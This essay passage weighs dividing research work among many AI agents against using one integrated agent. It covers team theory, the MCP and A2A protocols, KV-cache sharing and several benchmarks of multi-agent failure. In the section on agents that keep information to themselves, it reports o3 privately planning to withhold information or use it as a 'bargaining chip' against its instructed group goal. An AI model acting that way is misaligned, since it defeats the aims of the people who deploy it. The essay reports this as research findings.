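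Sun and colleagues prove a version of the argument for two AI agents that each see part of a problem. The agents' answers after talking depend only on the parts they have seen and on chance, so someone who has both parts could follow the same procedure and give the same answers. The best possible decision-maker with both parts must therefore do at least as well as any pair. Good communication can help a pair match that decision-maker but not outperform it.

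In this argument, the best integrated agent sets a ceiling for teams, but an actual integrated agent may perform well below it. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, a language model with the whole problem in its context may still reason badly about it. On puzzles that involve satisfying several constraints at once, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher than one copy with the full problem, so the collaboration tax was negative.

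It also ignores the cost of giving one decision-maker all the information. *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) studies that cost using the example of an engineer who has to program a set of computers to run several production units, with limited channels between them. Each unit has a manager who knows the local conditions and chooses a production method. A resource manager knows the total supply of a scarce input and divides it among the units.

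They compared four arrangements, each with the best possible decision rules. In the first, the managers don't communicate. In the second, they exchange a single round of messages, in which the resource manager announces a price and each unit replies with the amount it would demand. In the third, the units send the resource manager full details of their local conditions. In the fourth, everyone learns everything. The single round did exactly as well as sending the resource manager full details, because two facts about each unit could be combined into the one number the resource manager needed for the allocation.

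Full communication was still better, because each unit could then consider the other units' conditions when choosing its own method. But the percentage loss from the single round shrank towards zero as the number of units grew. Differences between many units largely average out, so each manager can predict its share quite well without hearing from the others.

This result is encouraging for services with narrow interfaces, but it depends on strong assumptions. Groves and Radner assume a simple quadratic relation between inputs and output, though they note that approximate versions hold more generally. They also treat the random conditions in each unit as independent. Most importantly, they assume that everyone knows in advance which number the recipient will need. Parts of a research project can meet this last condition. For example, the service that rents computers for the training runs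 only needs to know how much memory and time each run takes. But if an odd bump in the loss changes what the literature search should have looked for, no short message agreed on beforehand would have covered it.

### Where division still pays

Dividing the work can still be worthwhile when the assumptions behind the information argument fail, or when people care about something other than the best answer for a given amount of computation. The most obvious reason to divide it is speed. *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) models managers as information processors with limited capacity and measures efficiency by the number of processors and the delay before the organisation acts on what it has learned. An organisation can then be worthwhile because it reduces the delay, even if it needs more processors.

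For example, suppose the literature search has to cover 64 papers and an agent needs a minute for each. One agent takes 64 minutes. Eight agents take eight minutes, and if a coordinator then spends a minute on each of their eight summaries, the search finishes after 16 minutes but uses 72 minutes of processing. The extra eight minutes of processing are worthwhile if the next stage is waiting for the results, but not if the search runs overnight.

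Limited context also matters in this search. At 15,000 tokens each, the 64 papers total 960,000 tokens, while the lead agent that Anthropic described in 2025 lost anything beyond 200,000. An integrated agent with that limit could easily fit eight papers, but it would have to read all 64 in batches and write notes for itself, so it too would rely on incomplete summaries. This supports Drexler's suspicion that an integrated agent has hidden coordination costs, although an agent that wrote its own notes can reread a paper without asking anyone. The advantage of dividing the work shrinks as context windows grow, if models use the longer context well.

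Cheaper specialists can make division worthwhile even on an equal budget. In the starting example, suppose the sequential work and the 12 hours of coordination need an expensive model, but a cheaper one can do the 70 divisible hours just as fast and just as well. The team then costs less than the integrated agent if the cheaper model's price per hour is at least 17% lower. With only six hours of coordination, a 9% discount is enough. Cheaper coordination therefore helps services by making division worthwhile with smaller differences in price or skill. The difficult condition to meet is equal quality, and the cheaper planner and reviewer in Zettl and Gosmar's test did not meet it.

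Independent checks are valuable because the checker may not share the author's misunderstandings. Suppose an analysis is wrong one time in ten and a reviewer catches four out of five wrong analyses, which leaves an error rate of 2%. Now suppose half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the author and the reviewer share, perhaps because they are copies of the same model or have read the same misleading brief. If the reviewer catches none of those and four out of five of the rest, the error rate is 6%. In the single-agent runs of Sun and colleagues, the model reviewed its own answer before the final scoring, and the review added little to the score. But a single agent usually solved these puzzles anyway, so there were few errors to catch.

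An integrated agent can review its own work, but the history that led to a mistake is still in its context. A separate service can start from the plan, the code and the logs, without the first agent's reasons for thinking the work is correct. It would have a good chance of noticing that the schedule was longer than the training run, but it would have to read all three itself, which takes extra compute.

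## Can AI write the interfaces and translate between components?

A reviewer that starts from the plan, the code and the logs has to understand what the other services meant by them. The reply to Drexler's critics assumes that AI can ensure this by writing the interfaces between services and translating where they don't match. How far AI can do this depends on what an interface has to contain.

### Format, meaning and unstated assumptions

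An interface has three layers: the format of what one service passes to another, its meaning, and the assumptions that neither service states. In the learning-rate experiment, the training service sends the analysis service a log with the final loss of each run. The format is correct if the log has the expected fields and the loss is a number. A program can check this without knowing anything about the experiment.

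Suppose a correctly formatted log gives a loss of 3.00 per token, but the analysis service reads it as a loss per document. To compare it with published losses per token, the service divides by the average document length of 500 tokens and gets 0.006. A capable model would probably notice the error. A loss of 3.00 per token means that the model being measured typically gives the right next token a probability of about 5%, while 0.006 would mean more than 99%, which is far too high for a small model on ordinary text.

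Other confusions produce more plausible numbers. Some researchers average the loss within each document and then across documents, so short documents count as much as long ones. If one document of 100 tokens has a loss of 4 per token and another of 900 tokens has a loss of 3, the average over tokens is 3.1 and the average over documents is 3.5. Both are normal values for a small model, but they differ by 13%, while the schedules in *IMU-1* differed by at most 3.5%. If one schedule's loss comes from the log and the other's comes from a paper that averages the other way, comparing them can't show which schedule is better.

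The services may also agree that "loss" means loss per token and still misunderstand each other. The analysis service may assume the loss was measured on text the model had never seen, when the training service logged the loss on the training text. Neither specifies which text it means because neither considers the alternative.

AI helps with some layers more than others. Models can write and check formats with almost no effort. They can also convert between two definitions of a quantity if both are written down and the necessary data are available. For example, to convert a loss per token into a total loss per document, a program needs the number of tokens and documents. But a translator can't account for an unwritten assumption until someone notices it.

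### What the current standards cover

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard for connecting language models to tools such as databases and other programs. Each tool sits behind a server, and the application that runs the model acts as the client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, sets out the steps:

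1. The client asks the server for a list of its tools.
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which defines in machine-readable form what inputs the tool takes.
3. The model picks a tool, and the client sends the tool's name and the inputs.
4. The server checks the inputs and returns a result. If it has also published a schema for results, the result has to match it, and the client should check that it does.

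If the model sends a bad input, such as a departure date in the past, the server returns an explanation that the model can use to correct the input and try again. The reply to the critics works well at this level because the model fixes the error without human help.

In the specification's example of a weather tool, the schema requires the temperature to be a number, but only the free-text description mentions Celsius. If the server returned 72, meaning Fahrenheit, the result would pass the schema check. A loss per document in a field meant for a loss per token would also pass. A developer or a model could put the unit into the schema by adding a field that must contain the words "per token", but would do so only if it occurred to them that someone might misread the number.

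MCP also leaves the model to keep track of a project's history. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions, which used to link the requests in one conversation. A server that needs to store something between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now returns a label for it, and the model includes the label in later calls. In the learning-rate experiment, the label might identify a training run, and the model would have to keep track of which schedule the run tested.

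Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the current version. Each agent publishes a card with its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent reads the card and sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. The receiving agent can reply directly or open a task, which passes through states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed". The result comes back as an artifact. By default, the sender waits until the task ends or needs input. Ghumare considers this sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute research job. For longer jobs, the sender can check the state now and then, keep a connection open or ask for a notification.

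A2A is designed for a sender that cannot see the other agent's tools, memory or plan. This suits Drexler's idea of a bounded service, but it makes misunderstandings harder to detect. The analysis service can ask for the logs and find out when they are ready, but it cannot see the line of code that computed the loss unless the training service sends it.

Both standards let the receiver ask questions. An A2A task can enter a state that signals a need for input, and an MCP server can answer a call by requesting more information. But an agent asks only if it notices that something is unclear, and the analysis service has no reason to ask about a log with every field filled in.

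*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 agent protocols and found that most support delivering and structuring messages well but do little to clarify or verify their meaning. Developers then handle meaning in prompts, wrapper programs and the coordinator's logic, which creates hidden maintenance work. Older protocols such as KQML, from the 1990s, defined meaning formally, but they depended on handcrafted ontologies (formal dictionaries of concepts and their relations) that were often too rigid for open-ended use. A language model could write and update such ontologies much more cheaply than people can, but it would still have to anticipate which terms the services might confuse.

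### Agents that write their own protocols

Agents can also agree on a protocol among themselves. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) built a system for this called Agora, described in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*. They started from a trade-off between natural language, which can express almost anything but needs a language model to process every message, and fixed programs, which are much cheaper to run but handle only what their programmers foresaw.

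In Agora, an agent sends a query with the hash of a protocol document, which describes the format and meaning of the messages in plain text. A program computes the hash from the document's text, so any change to the document changes the hash. If the receiving agent has a program for that document, it runs the program without using a language model. Otherwise, its language model handles the query. When similar queries keep coming, the model writes a program to answer them. The agents use natural language for rare requests, for negotiating new protocols, and when a program fails.

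In a demonstration with 100 agents, this cut the cost about fivefold compared with using natural language throughout. The saving is only in the cost of communication, so it doesn't show that the agents would do better than an integrated agent, which has no other agents to communicate with.

The saving also depends on how often the protocol is used. Suppose that negotiating a protocol and writing the program take as much computation as answering 20 messages in natural language. The protocol then saves computation only after the twentieth message. A training service that reports the loss every 100 steps sends 1,000 reports in a run of 100,000 steps, so a program is well worth writing. The design service sends its plan once, or a few times if the plan changes, so it gains almost nothing from a special protocol, even though the plan is probably harder to communicate than the loss reports.

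Agora's documents cover meaning as well as format, so a document could state that a reported loss is per token and was measured on unseen text. If the document leaves this out, the agents may be worse off than before. The program passes on the wrong kind of loss without failing, so the agents never go back to natural language, and no language model checks whether the number is suspiciously low.

Human-maintained standards have spread widely since 2024. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of the software kits for MCP have passed 400 million, a fourfold increase in the year to July. Models can still write tool descriptions and messages within these standards, but they don't negotiate the protocol. This is less flexible than Agora, but every developer's tools already support the format.

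### Passing internal states instead of text

Services can translate through numerical representations instead of words. Drexler proposes matching tasks to services by comparing their numerical representations, which requires a common numerical space for both. Models had already learned such spaces for other pairs, such as recipes and images of food, where a recipe lands near the matching image. Drexler also mentions a closer precedent for passing on content, a Google translation system that connected pairs of languages through what seemed to be a language-independent representation of a sentence's meaning.

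Recent systems pass internal representations directly from one agent to another. As a language model reads, each of its layers computes numbers called keys and values for every token. The model stores them in a KV cache and uses them to produce the next token. Normally, an agent writes its conclusions as text, and the next agent reads the text and computes its own keys and values. In a system called LatentMAS, the next agent receives the first agent's cache instead. *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains why this is possible by treating the next token as depending only on the stored keys and values, not on the words behind them. The system can therefore join one agent's cache to another's and renumber the positions as one continuous sequence.

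LatentMAS agents also do some of their reasoning without writing text. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) describes how the model's final internal state at each step becomes its next input, so the model doesn't have to choose a token. This saves the tokens the agents would have written and the time the next agent would have spent reading them. According to *KVMARK* (2026), a paper on protecting caches from tampering, LatentMAS is consistently more accurate than text pipelines on tests of mathematics, common sense and programming, and needs no extra training.

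Caches take up far more space than text. A model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes per number, needs about 131 kilobytes per token. A history of 10,000 tokens takes 1.3 gigabytes, compared with about 40 kilobytes as text. One method that *KVMARK* mentions keeps only 10 to 20% of the positions. CacheBack, the method in the September paper on receiver-conditioned communication, uses the receiver's question to choose which positions to send. It was faster and more accurate than text messages of the same size that also used the question.

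Of these methods, passing a cache conveys unstated assumptions best. If the training service read the code that computes the loss, the analysis service receives the representation of that code along with the result. It can then work out that the loss is per token and comes from the training text, even though nobody mentioned it. But people cannot read a cache as they would a message, and a service that takes over the whole history loses the short context that made dividing the work attractive. Sending only selected positions keeps the context short, but the receiver has to ask the right question. If the analysis service asks which schedule ended with the lower loss, the selection may well leave out the code that shows how the training service measured the loss.

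Sharing caches is easiest between copies of the same model. Different models generally need a learned conversion, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) takes a weighted average of the caches of models that differ in size and ability, but the caches must have the same dimensions. This may improve the answer, but it doesn't save the second model any reading, because both models must first read the same prompt. There is no common standard yet: *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, lists nine methods that pass caches and others that pass different internal representations. Efficient exchange of internal states therefore suits a team of identical models better than the varied specialists in Drexler's report.

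### Two features in one codebase

Parts that change at the same time are harder to combine than the finished parts that services pass on in the cases so far. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task asks for two features. In one example, one agent changes how a program saves images so that they can be edited, while the other adds backups to the same saving process. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of features to make sure the features are compatible. In 77.3% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions conflict, so the agents have to coordinate.

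Each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the code. It can message the other agent at any time, and the message appears in the other's prompt at the next step. At the end, software merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent implements both features.

Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half as often as a single agent. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, and the researchers saw no gains from a higher limit, so the pairs did not fail for lack of steps. In a smaller test on 46 evidently easier tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

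Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. Messaging reduced merge conflicts for most models but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Pairs that sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the rest. But a clean merge only shows that the changes fit into the same files. In one case, the agents agreed exactly who would edit which lines but never discussed the parameter values their code should use, so the merged program failed. Like the misread loss, this was an error in meaning despite a valid format.

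Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to identify the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described what it was doing, but the other didn't take this into account. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. Only the remaining 26% were failures to share information or answer questions, and better translation would help mostly with these. For the broken promises, the researchers suggest commitments that the partner can check, such as pasting in the first line of a new function, which shows its name and inputs.

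The test is harsh on teams in some ways, since the agents couldn't see each other's code and no coordinator checked that their plans were compatible. A developer who wanted both features could have the second agent start from the first one's finished code, which would avoid most conflicts but give up the parallel work. The models also date from 2025. Still, the results show that capable agents need more than a channel and a common language to make their work fit together.

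### Interfaces that nobody could write in advance

Writing an interface in advance requires knowing what data it will have to carry. Suppose the design service asks for the average loss per token every 100 steps, and the analysis service later suspects that the new schedule helps only with long documents. To check, the analysis service needs the loss and length of each document, but the log contains only averages, and no translator can recover the individual values from them. The design service, like Coase's buyer under a long contract, cannot settle the details in advance.

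The best answer to this objection is that AI can quickly rewrite an interface that turns out to be wrong. If the analysis service needs two more columns, the training service can change a few lines of code and test the saved models again on the same documents. A request that might have waited days for a programmer could take an AI a few minutes. Groves and Radner's narrow interfaces required everyone to know beforehand which number the recipient would need. Services that can rewrite their interfaces quickly can start with a narrow one and widen it when needed.

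The standards allow for this. When an MCP server's tools change, the server can notify its clients, which then fetch the new list. The standard itself changes more slowly. In November, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced two releases a year, with planning to start eight months before each. This is not a great obstacle to a research project, because its services can change their tool descriptions without waiting for a new version of the standard.

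But writing the new interface is only part of the work of changing it. Every service that uses the interface also has to learn of the change. Khatua and colleagues list a failure in which an agent keeps building for an outdated interface because the messages about the change were ambiguous. Agora's codes would help here, since a changed document has a new code and a service with the old program can tell that it doesn't match. Still, if the meaning of "loss" changes, the code, the training run, the analysis and the write-up may all need checking, however quickly an AI rewrote the definition.

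The cost also depends on whether the training service saved the trained models. If it did, measuring the loss of each document takes one short extra run. If it saved only the log, the laboratory has to repeat the training. An integrated agent might also have kept only the log, so the repeated training isn't necessarily a coordination cost. Dividing the work adds the effort and delay of passing on the request, and the risk that no service makes the request at all.

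Making code easier to write does little to reduce that risk. As with the odd bump in the loss, the analysis service may have no reason to ask, because the clue, such as a line of code that cuts off long documents, is in the training service's context. A laboratory can make separate services more likely to find such clues by keeping the code, the full logs and the saved models where every service can read them, but the services then have to use tokens to read material that usually doesn't matter.

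## Do better models lose less when they must work together?

Even if every service can read the code and the logs, one of them has to ask the right question about them, and a better model may be better at asking. If so, the loss from dividing a problem should shrink as models improve. Sun and colleagues found that it does. They used puzzles that one model can solve alone, so a pair's losses come from having to work together. But they tested only pairs of agents looking for the same answer. In larger groups, or when agents each have their own tasks, the losses are much less closely related to the models' ability.

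### What a pair loses

Each puzzle comes in a full and a split version. In the full version of a maze, the model sees every wall, the start and the goal. In the split version, two copies of the model each get the grid with roughly half its cells blank, though no cell is blank for both. The copies message each other until one ends the conversation with an answer or they reach 50 exchanges. A program then scores the answer between 0 and 1. For a maze, the score is the length of the valid part of the route divided by the length of the shortest route.

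The collaboration tax of a model *M* on a task *T* is

tax(*M*, *T*) = *s*<sub>solo</sub>(*M*, *T*) − *s*<sub>pair</sub>(*M*, *T*)

where *s*<sub>solo</sub> is the model's average score with the whole problem and *s*<sub>pair</sub> is the average score of two copies with one part each. Both are averages over 50 runs. A model that scores 0.9 alone and 0.6 in a pair has a tax of 0.3, which is a third of its solo score.

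Sun and colleagues tested 11 models on 32 tasks. The spatial tasks involve finding routes through mazes, streets or terrain. The relational tasks involve answering questions about networks and family trees, and the constraint tasks include scheduling meetings, packing bins and seating guests. In a second test, one agent received both partial views and had to merge them. The table shows the averages over all 11 models.

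| Tasks | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each | Share of solo score that pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Relational | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24% |
| Constraint | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 15% |

A single agent loses very little when it merges two partial views. Between 80% and 86% of the loss appears only when two agents have to merge them in conversation, so most of it comes from coordination itself.

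On average, pairs lost 28% of the solo score. The weakest models lost about half, and the loss shrank steadily as models got stronger. GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 in pairs, a loss of about 6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.945 to 0.869, or about 8%.

This is the best evidence for the reply to Drexler's critics, but the decline is steady partly because the researchers ordered the models by their overall averages in the experiment, not by an outside measure of capability. GPT-5 is clearly more capable than GPT-4.1 nano, one of the smallest models in the test, so the broad trend is believable, though the perfect order is less so.

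Every model also gets the same puzzles. GPT-5 solves nearly all of them alone, so its small loss in a pair comes from problems far below its limit. A laboratory with a better model will probably give it harder problems, and the loss on those could be larger. Sun and colleagues point out that their puzzles are synthetic and unlike the work that companies give to teams of agents, such as editing code together. The newest model they tested was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Opus 5.5, which came later, gained nothing from a planner and a reviewer in Zettl and Gosmar's test, but that test measured the effect of adding roles, not of splitting information between agents.

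The split maze comes from *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) by Davidson and colleagues, who also compared one model with two copies that each saw half the maze. According to Sun and colleagues, Davidson's group recovered most of the loss with a relay, in which a stronger model starts the conversation.

Sun and colleagues also paired a strong model with a weak one, GPT-4.1 nano. Which model began made little difference. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the strong partner, the mixed pair scored 0.73 either way. With GPT-5, it scored 0.71 when GPT-5 began and 0.76 when the weaker model did. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93 and two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35, so the mixed pair scored below the strong pair but well above the midpoint of 0.64. The pattern was the same with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A strong model can apparently make up for much of a weak partner's poor performance, but in all three cases it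 would have done better solving the whole problem alone. This weakens the case for saving money by giving some roles to cheaper models, at least when the cheaper model holds facts that no other model has.

### Habits that a prompt can change

To find out what goes wrong, the researchers had a language model describe 700 failed conversations without suggesting any causes to it. They grouped the descriptions into 16 themes and the themes into four stages at which a conversation can fail:

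1. Grounding. Every claim should come from something that one of the agents can see. On a street map, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed walls with the rows and columns swapped. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, so the pair planned a route around walls that did not exist.
2. Querying. An agent should ask for the facts it lacks. Two copies of GPT-4o mini, each with six clues to a logic puzzle, took turns announcing their clues and never asked for one. They got one of the 12 answers right.
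3. Integration. Someone should write down the combined picture before the pair decides anything. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first step through a maze and then ended the conversation without ever combining their maps.
4. Re-derivation. The partner should work through the answer before accepting it. Another copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew a combined map with a wall in one cell, sent its route through that cell and closed the conversation in the same message.

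About two-thirds of the failed conversations fell short at two or more stages, and 13% fell short at none, so the listed stages don't explain every failure.

The same habits would help in the learning-rate experiment. A service that must cite a source for its claims would look up the line of code that computes the loss before it reports a loss on unseen text. A service that writes down the combined settings before the analysis would probably notice that the schedule is longer than the training run.

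Sun and colleagues then added four instructions to the prompt, one for each stage. Agents had to cite the source of every number, ask at least one specific question, list the combined facts before proposing an answer, and let the partner redo the work before anyone ended the conversation. This recovered about 38% of the tax, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. The gain was largest on the constraint tasks, at 53%, and smallest on the spatial ones, at 27%. Removing the instruction about redoing the work eliminated almost all of the gain on spatial tasks, and removing the one about citing sources did the same on relational tasks.

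The conversations shortened from 18 turns to 16, but each message became longer, and the total text grew by 43%. The pairs made fewer errors but used more tokens, so part of the coordination overhead shifted from errors to tokens. The size of the gain is uncertain because the average score rose by 0.079 in the main results but by only 0.037 in an appendix on 31 of the tasks.

Still, a prompt cannot make a model more intelligent. If four sentences in a prompt remove a third of the loss, a good part of the loss must come from habits, which developers can change through training. The loss for pairs could therefore plausibly keep falling even without large gains in reasoning.

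The puzzles leave out failures caused by poor specifications. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), a widely cited paper by Cemri and colleagues, classifies failures in teams of agents into fourteen types. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review by Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais of 27 papers on the failures of agents, describes these types in three groups: poor specifications, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. Sun and colleagues' first three stages belong roughly to misalignment, and the fourth to verification. No stage covers specification, because the researchers wrote the tasks and divided the information themselves. In a real project, a coordinator has to do both and can do both badly, as Anthropic's engineers found. The collaboration tax therefore probably understates how much a laboratory loses by dividing a project.

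### Agents that keep information to themselves

The two agents in a puzzle share one score, but services in a larger project often have separate jobs, and one may finish its own without passing on what others need. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tests whether agents help in that situation when helping has no downside for them.

Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. The researchers scatter 100 pieces of information among them, and each agent always has two tasks, each of which needs four particular pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. Agents can ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like, and they keep a copy of any piece they send. The researchers prompt every agent to maximise the whole group's revenue, but only the agent that submits a task earns revenue from it, so sending a piece earns the sender nothing.

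The best strategy is to ask for everything you lack, send whatever others ask for, and submit tasks as soon as they are complete. A simple program that did this finished 204 tasks. The researchers compared eight models from 2025 with that ceiling. To separate willingness from skill, they also ran two partly automated versions. In one, software sent all the requests, so the agents only had to answer them. In the other, software answered the requests, so the agents only had to ask and submit.

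| Model | Normal game | Software sends requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 finished 17% of the possible tasks, while the weaker o3-mini finished 50%. Across all eight models, the correlation between output and a public ranking based on people's votes was only 0.16, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but these results don't show the steady improvement that Sun and colleagues found.

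The OpenAI models o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini could clearly do the work, since they finished more than 90% of the tasks when software answered their requests. But they did badly when they had to answer the requests themselves. The researchers conclude that these models withhold information, citing private notes that agents wrote before acting. In 39% of o3's notes, the agent planned to withhold something or use it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

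This explanation is incomplete for o3-mini, which answered about 95% of requests in the normal game but did much worse when software sent the requests. Perhaps there were too many automatic requests for the agents to handle, which would be a failure of skill or of the setup rather than of willingness.

Two simple remedies helped. When the prompt gave the best strategy in three short rules, GPT-5-mini doubled its output and o3 finished 83% more tasks. When senders earned a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they shared, o3 finished 100 tasks instead of 34, still less than half the ceiling. The bonus made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already shared freely. Hiding the other agents' revenues raised output for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, which finished 15% fewer tasks.

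Developers of services have an easier problem than the one in this game. A service exists to answer requests, and developers don't have to pay services separately or show them each other's earnings. The three rules also amount to a simple interface that takes little work to write. But developers have to know that the rules are necessary. Replacing o3-mini with the more capable o3 in the same system would have cut its output by two-thirds.

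### Larger teams

When the group in the same game doubles to 20 agents, the ceiling rises to about 400 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 79% of the ceiling to 73%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 65% to 51%, and DeepSeek-R1 by at least half, to 20%. The weak performers had little room to fall, and o3 stayed at about 18%. The larger drops in pipeline efficiency mentioned earlier overstate the effect, because the figures for the two group sizes aren't comparable. For ten agents, pipeline efficiency is the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, but for 20 agents, the published figures equal finished tasks divided by 400.

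*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) went beyond 20 agents, running teams of 2 to 100 copies of a model on 30 computing tasks. Each agent holds one piece of the data and has to find an answer that depends on all of it. The tasks have three levels. On the first, agents only need to combine separate results, for example to find the largest number. On the second, each agent needs something from its neighbours, as in a running total along a list. On the third, any agent may need data from any other, as in sorting the whole list. In the learning-rate experiment, picking the run with the lowest loss is a first-level task. Checking whether the assumptions of all six stages fit together is closer to the third.

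The researchers also gave one agent all the data and calculated how much of that agent's success rate the team lost. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025.

| Agents | Combining results | Exchange with neighbours | Exchange among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| 10 | 33% | 70% | 85% |
| 50 | 46% | 80% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 62% | 100% |

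The loss grows with team size and with how much the agents depend on each other. With 50 agents, no agent solved a third-level task. The dip in the second column at 100 agents probably means little, because by then the single agent solved only 13% of those tasks, and the researchers ran each team configuration only once.

This test uses a strict measure of success, the share of agents that submit the complete correct answer. A research project needs only one correct answer, which a coordinator could collect and pass on. But the test was easier in other ways, because the data were tiny and the tasks had definite solutions, whereas services in a research project also have to work out what to compute.

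The test used three open models from 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did best at every team size. With two agents it was right 61% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-OSS-120B and 17% for Qwen3-Next-80B. With 100 agents, the figures were 18%, 6% and 1%. As the team and the data grew, DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore kept about 30% of its two-agent success rate, while Qwen3-Next-80B kept only 8%. But on third-level tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 still fell from 36% with two agents to zero with 50, so a large enough team can cancel out a better model's advantage.

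One reason is that agents in larger teams must divide their attention among more partners. In teams of two, each copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 sent about three messages to its partner. In teams of 100, each sent about 14 messages but had 99 partners. The number of possible channels multiplied, as Brooks described, but most pairs of agents never exchanged a message directly. The context window wasn't the limit, since the agents used less than a tenth of it on average.

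Liu and colleagues also sorted a sample of runs by what went wrong. In 37%, some agent submitted too early. One agent in a team of 100 contacted only 28 others before answering 208, when the correct value was 114. In 30% the agents did not agree, and in 29% they had all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had more than one fault. Submitting too early resembles the failure to ask that Sun and colleagues found in pairs, and a better model may well learn to notice that it lacks data. But disagreement grows with the number of agents. A pair can submit at most two different answers, while in one run with 100 agents, 86 settled on one value and the other 14 submitted 11 different ones.

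Better models should also make fewer calculation errors. The researchers found that agents tried to verify their results in more than 95% of runs, whether or not the run succeeded. Asking agents to check their results, as Sun and colleagues do in their prompt, may therefore help less in big teams, where agents already check and still make mistakes.

### When extra agents bring no new information

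In all these tests, each agent holds facts that the others need. Laboratories also use teams in which every agent sees the same question and the extra agents only add opinions, for example as reviewers. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, varied the size of such a team from one to eight agents, all running on the same model. The agents speak in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said before, and the first agent then gives the final answer.

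Of the 2024 models tested, the small ones, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, only got worse as agents were added. The larger ones, Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, improved on many subjects up to a certain team size and then declined. There seems to be a minimum capability below which discussion does harm and above which a few extra agents can help. This supports a modest version of the reply to Drexler's critics, in which better models make small teams worthwhile but don't remove the penalty for large ones.

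Adding agents also makes the conversation longer, and models can lose track of long texts. To test whether length alone caused the decline, Li and colleagues padded the shorter conversations with neutral filler until all were equally long. In abstract algebra, Qwen2.5 72B's score still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. They conclude that coordination caused the decline, not length. But filler is easier to ignore than the arguments of seven other agents, so the test doesn't fully separate the effects of length and coordination.

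The sample behind this curve is small. The team answered 17 questions per subject three times each, so the rise from 61% to 73% is a change from 31 correct answers to 37 out of 51, and the fall to 65% is four fewer correct answers. A few lucky guesses could produce part of the pattern. Similar patterns in several subjects and in a second system are more convincing. In the second system, agents debate in a shared chat and software chooses the next speaker. There, Llama-3.1 70B reached 75% in abstract algebra with four or five agents and dropped to 50% with six. In philosophy, it declined from 94% with two agents to 87% with eight.

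The loss in accuracy also depended on the task. It was largest in algebra and formal logic, where one wrong step spoils everything after it. In philosophy, the larger Llama model partly recovered with eight agents in the original system. Li and colleagues found that in one of these discussions, most agents repeated the answer the model already favoured, which outweighed a few mistaken objections and made the team look more reliable without improving its reasoning.

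A single agent that reasoned step by step matched or beat the best of these teams in abstract algebra and clearly beat all of them in competition mathematics. It also used far fewer tokens, because each agent added to a team reads what all the others have written, so the number of tokens grows with roughly the square of the team size.

### Why overload does not rescue the team

Dividing the work should be most attractive when there is too much for one agent, and the largest runs by Liu and colleagues come close to that. Their tasks grow with the team because each new agent brings its own data. With the data of two agents, a single copy of GPT-OSS-120B solved between 80% and 97% of the tasks at each level. With the data of 100, it solved 20% of first-level tasks, 13% of second-level tasks and 10% of third-level tasks. The team of 100 did worse, solving 10%, 5% and 0%.

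All the data fit in the single agent's context window. The pieces averaged about 300 tokens each, so 100 pieces took up around 30,000 of the 128,000 tokens available. The agent still failed to carry out a long calculation correctly. Each member of the team had only a small part to process, which should have been an advantage, but the team could not combine the parts.

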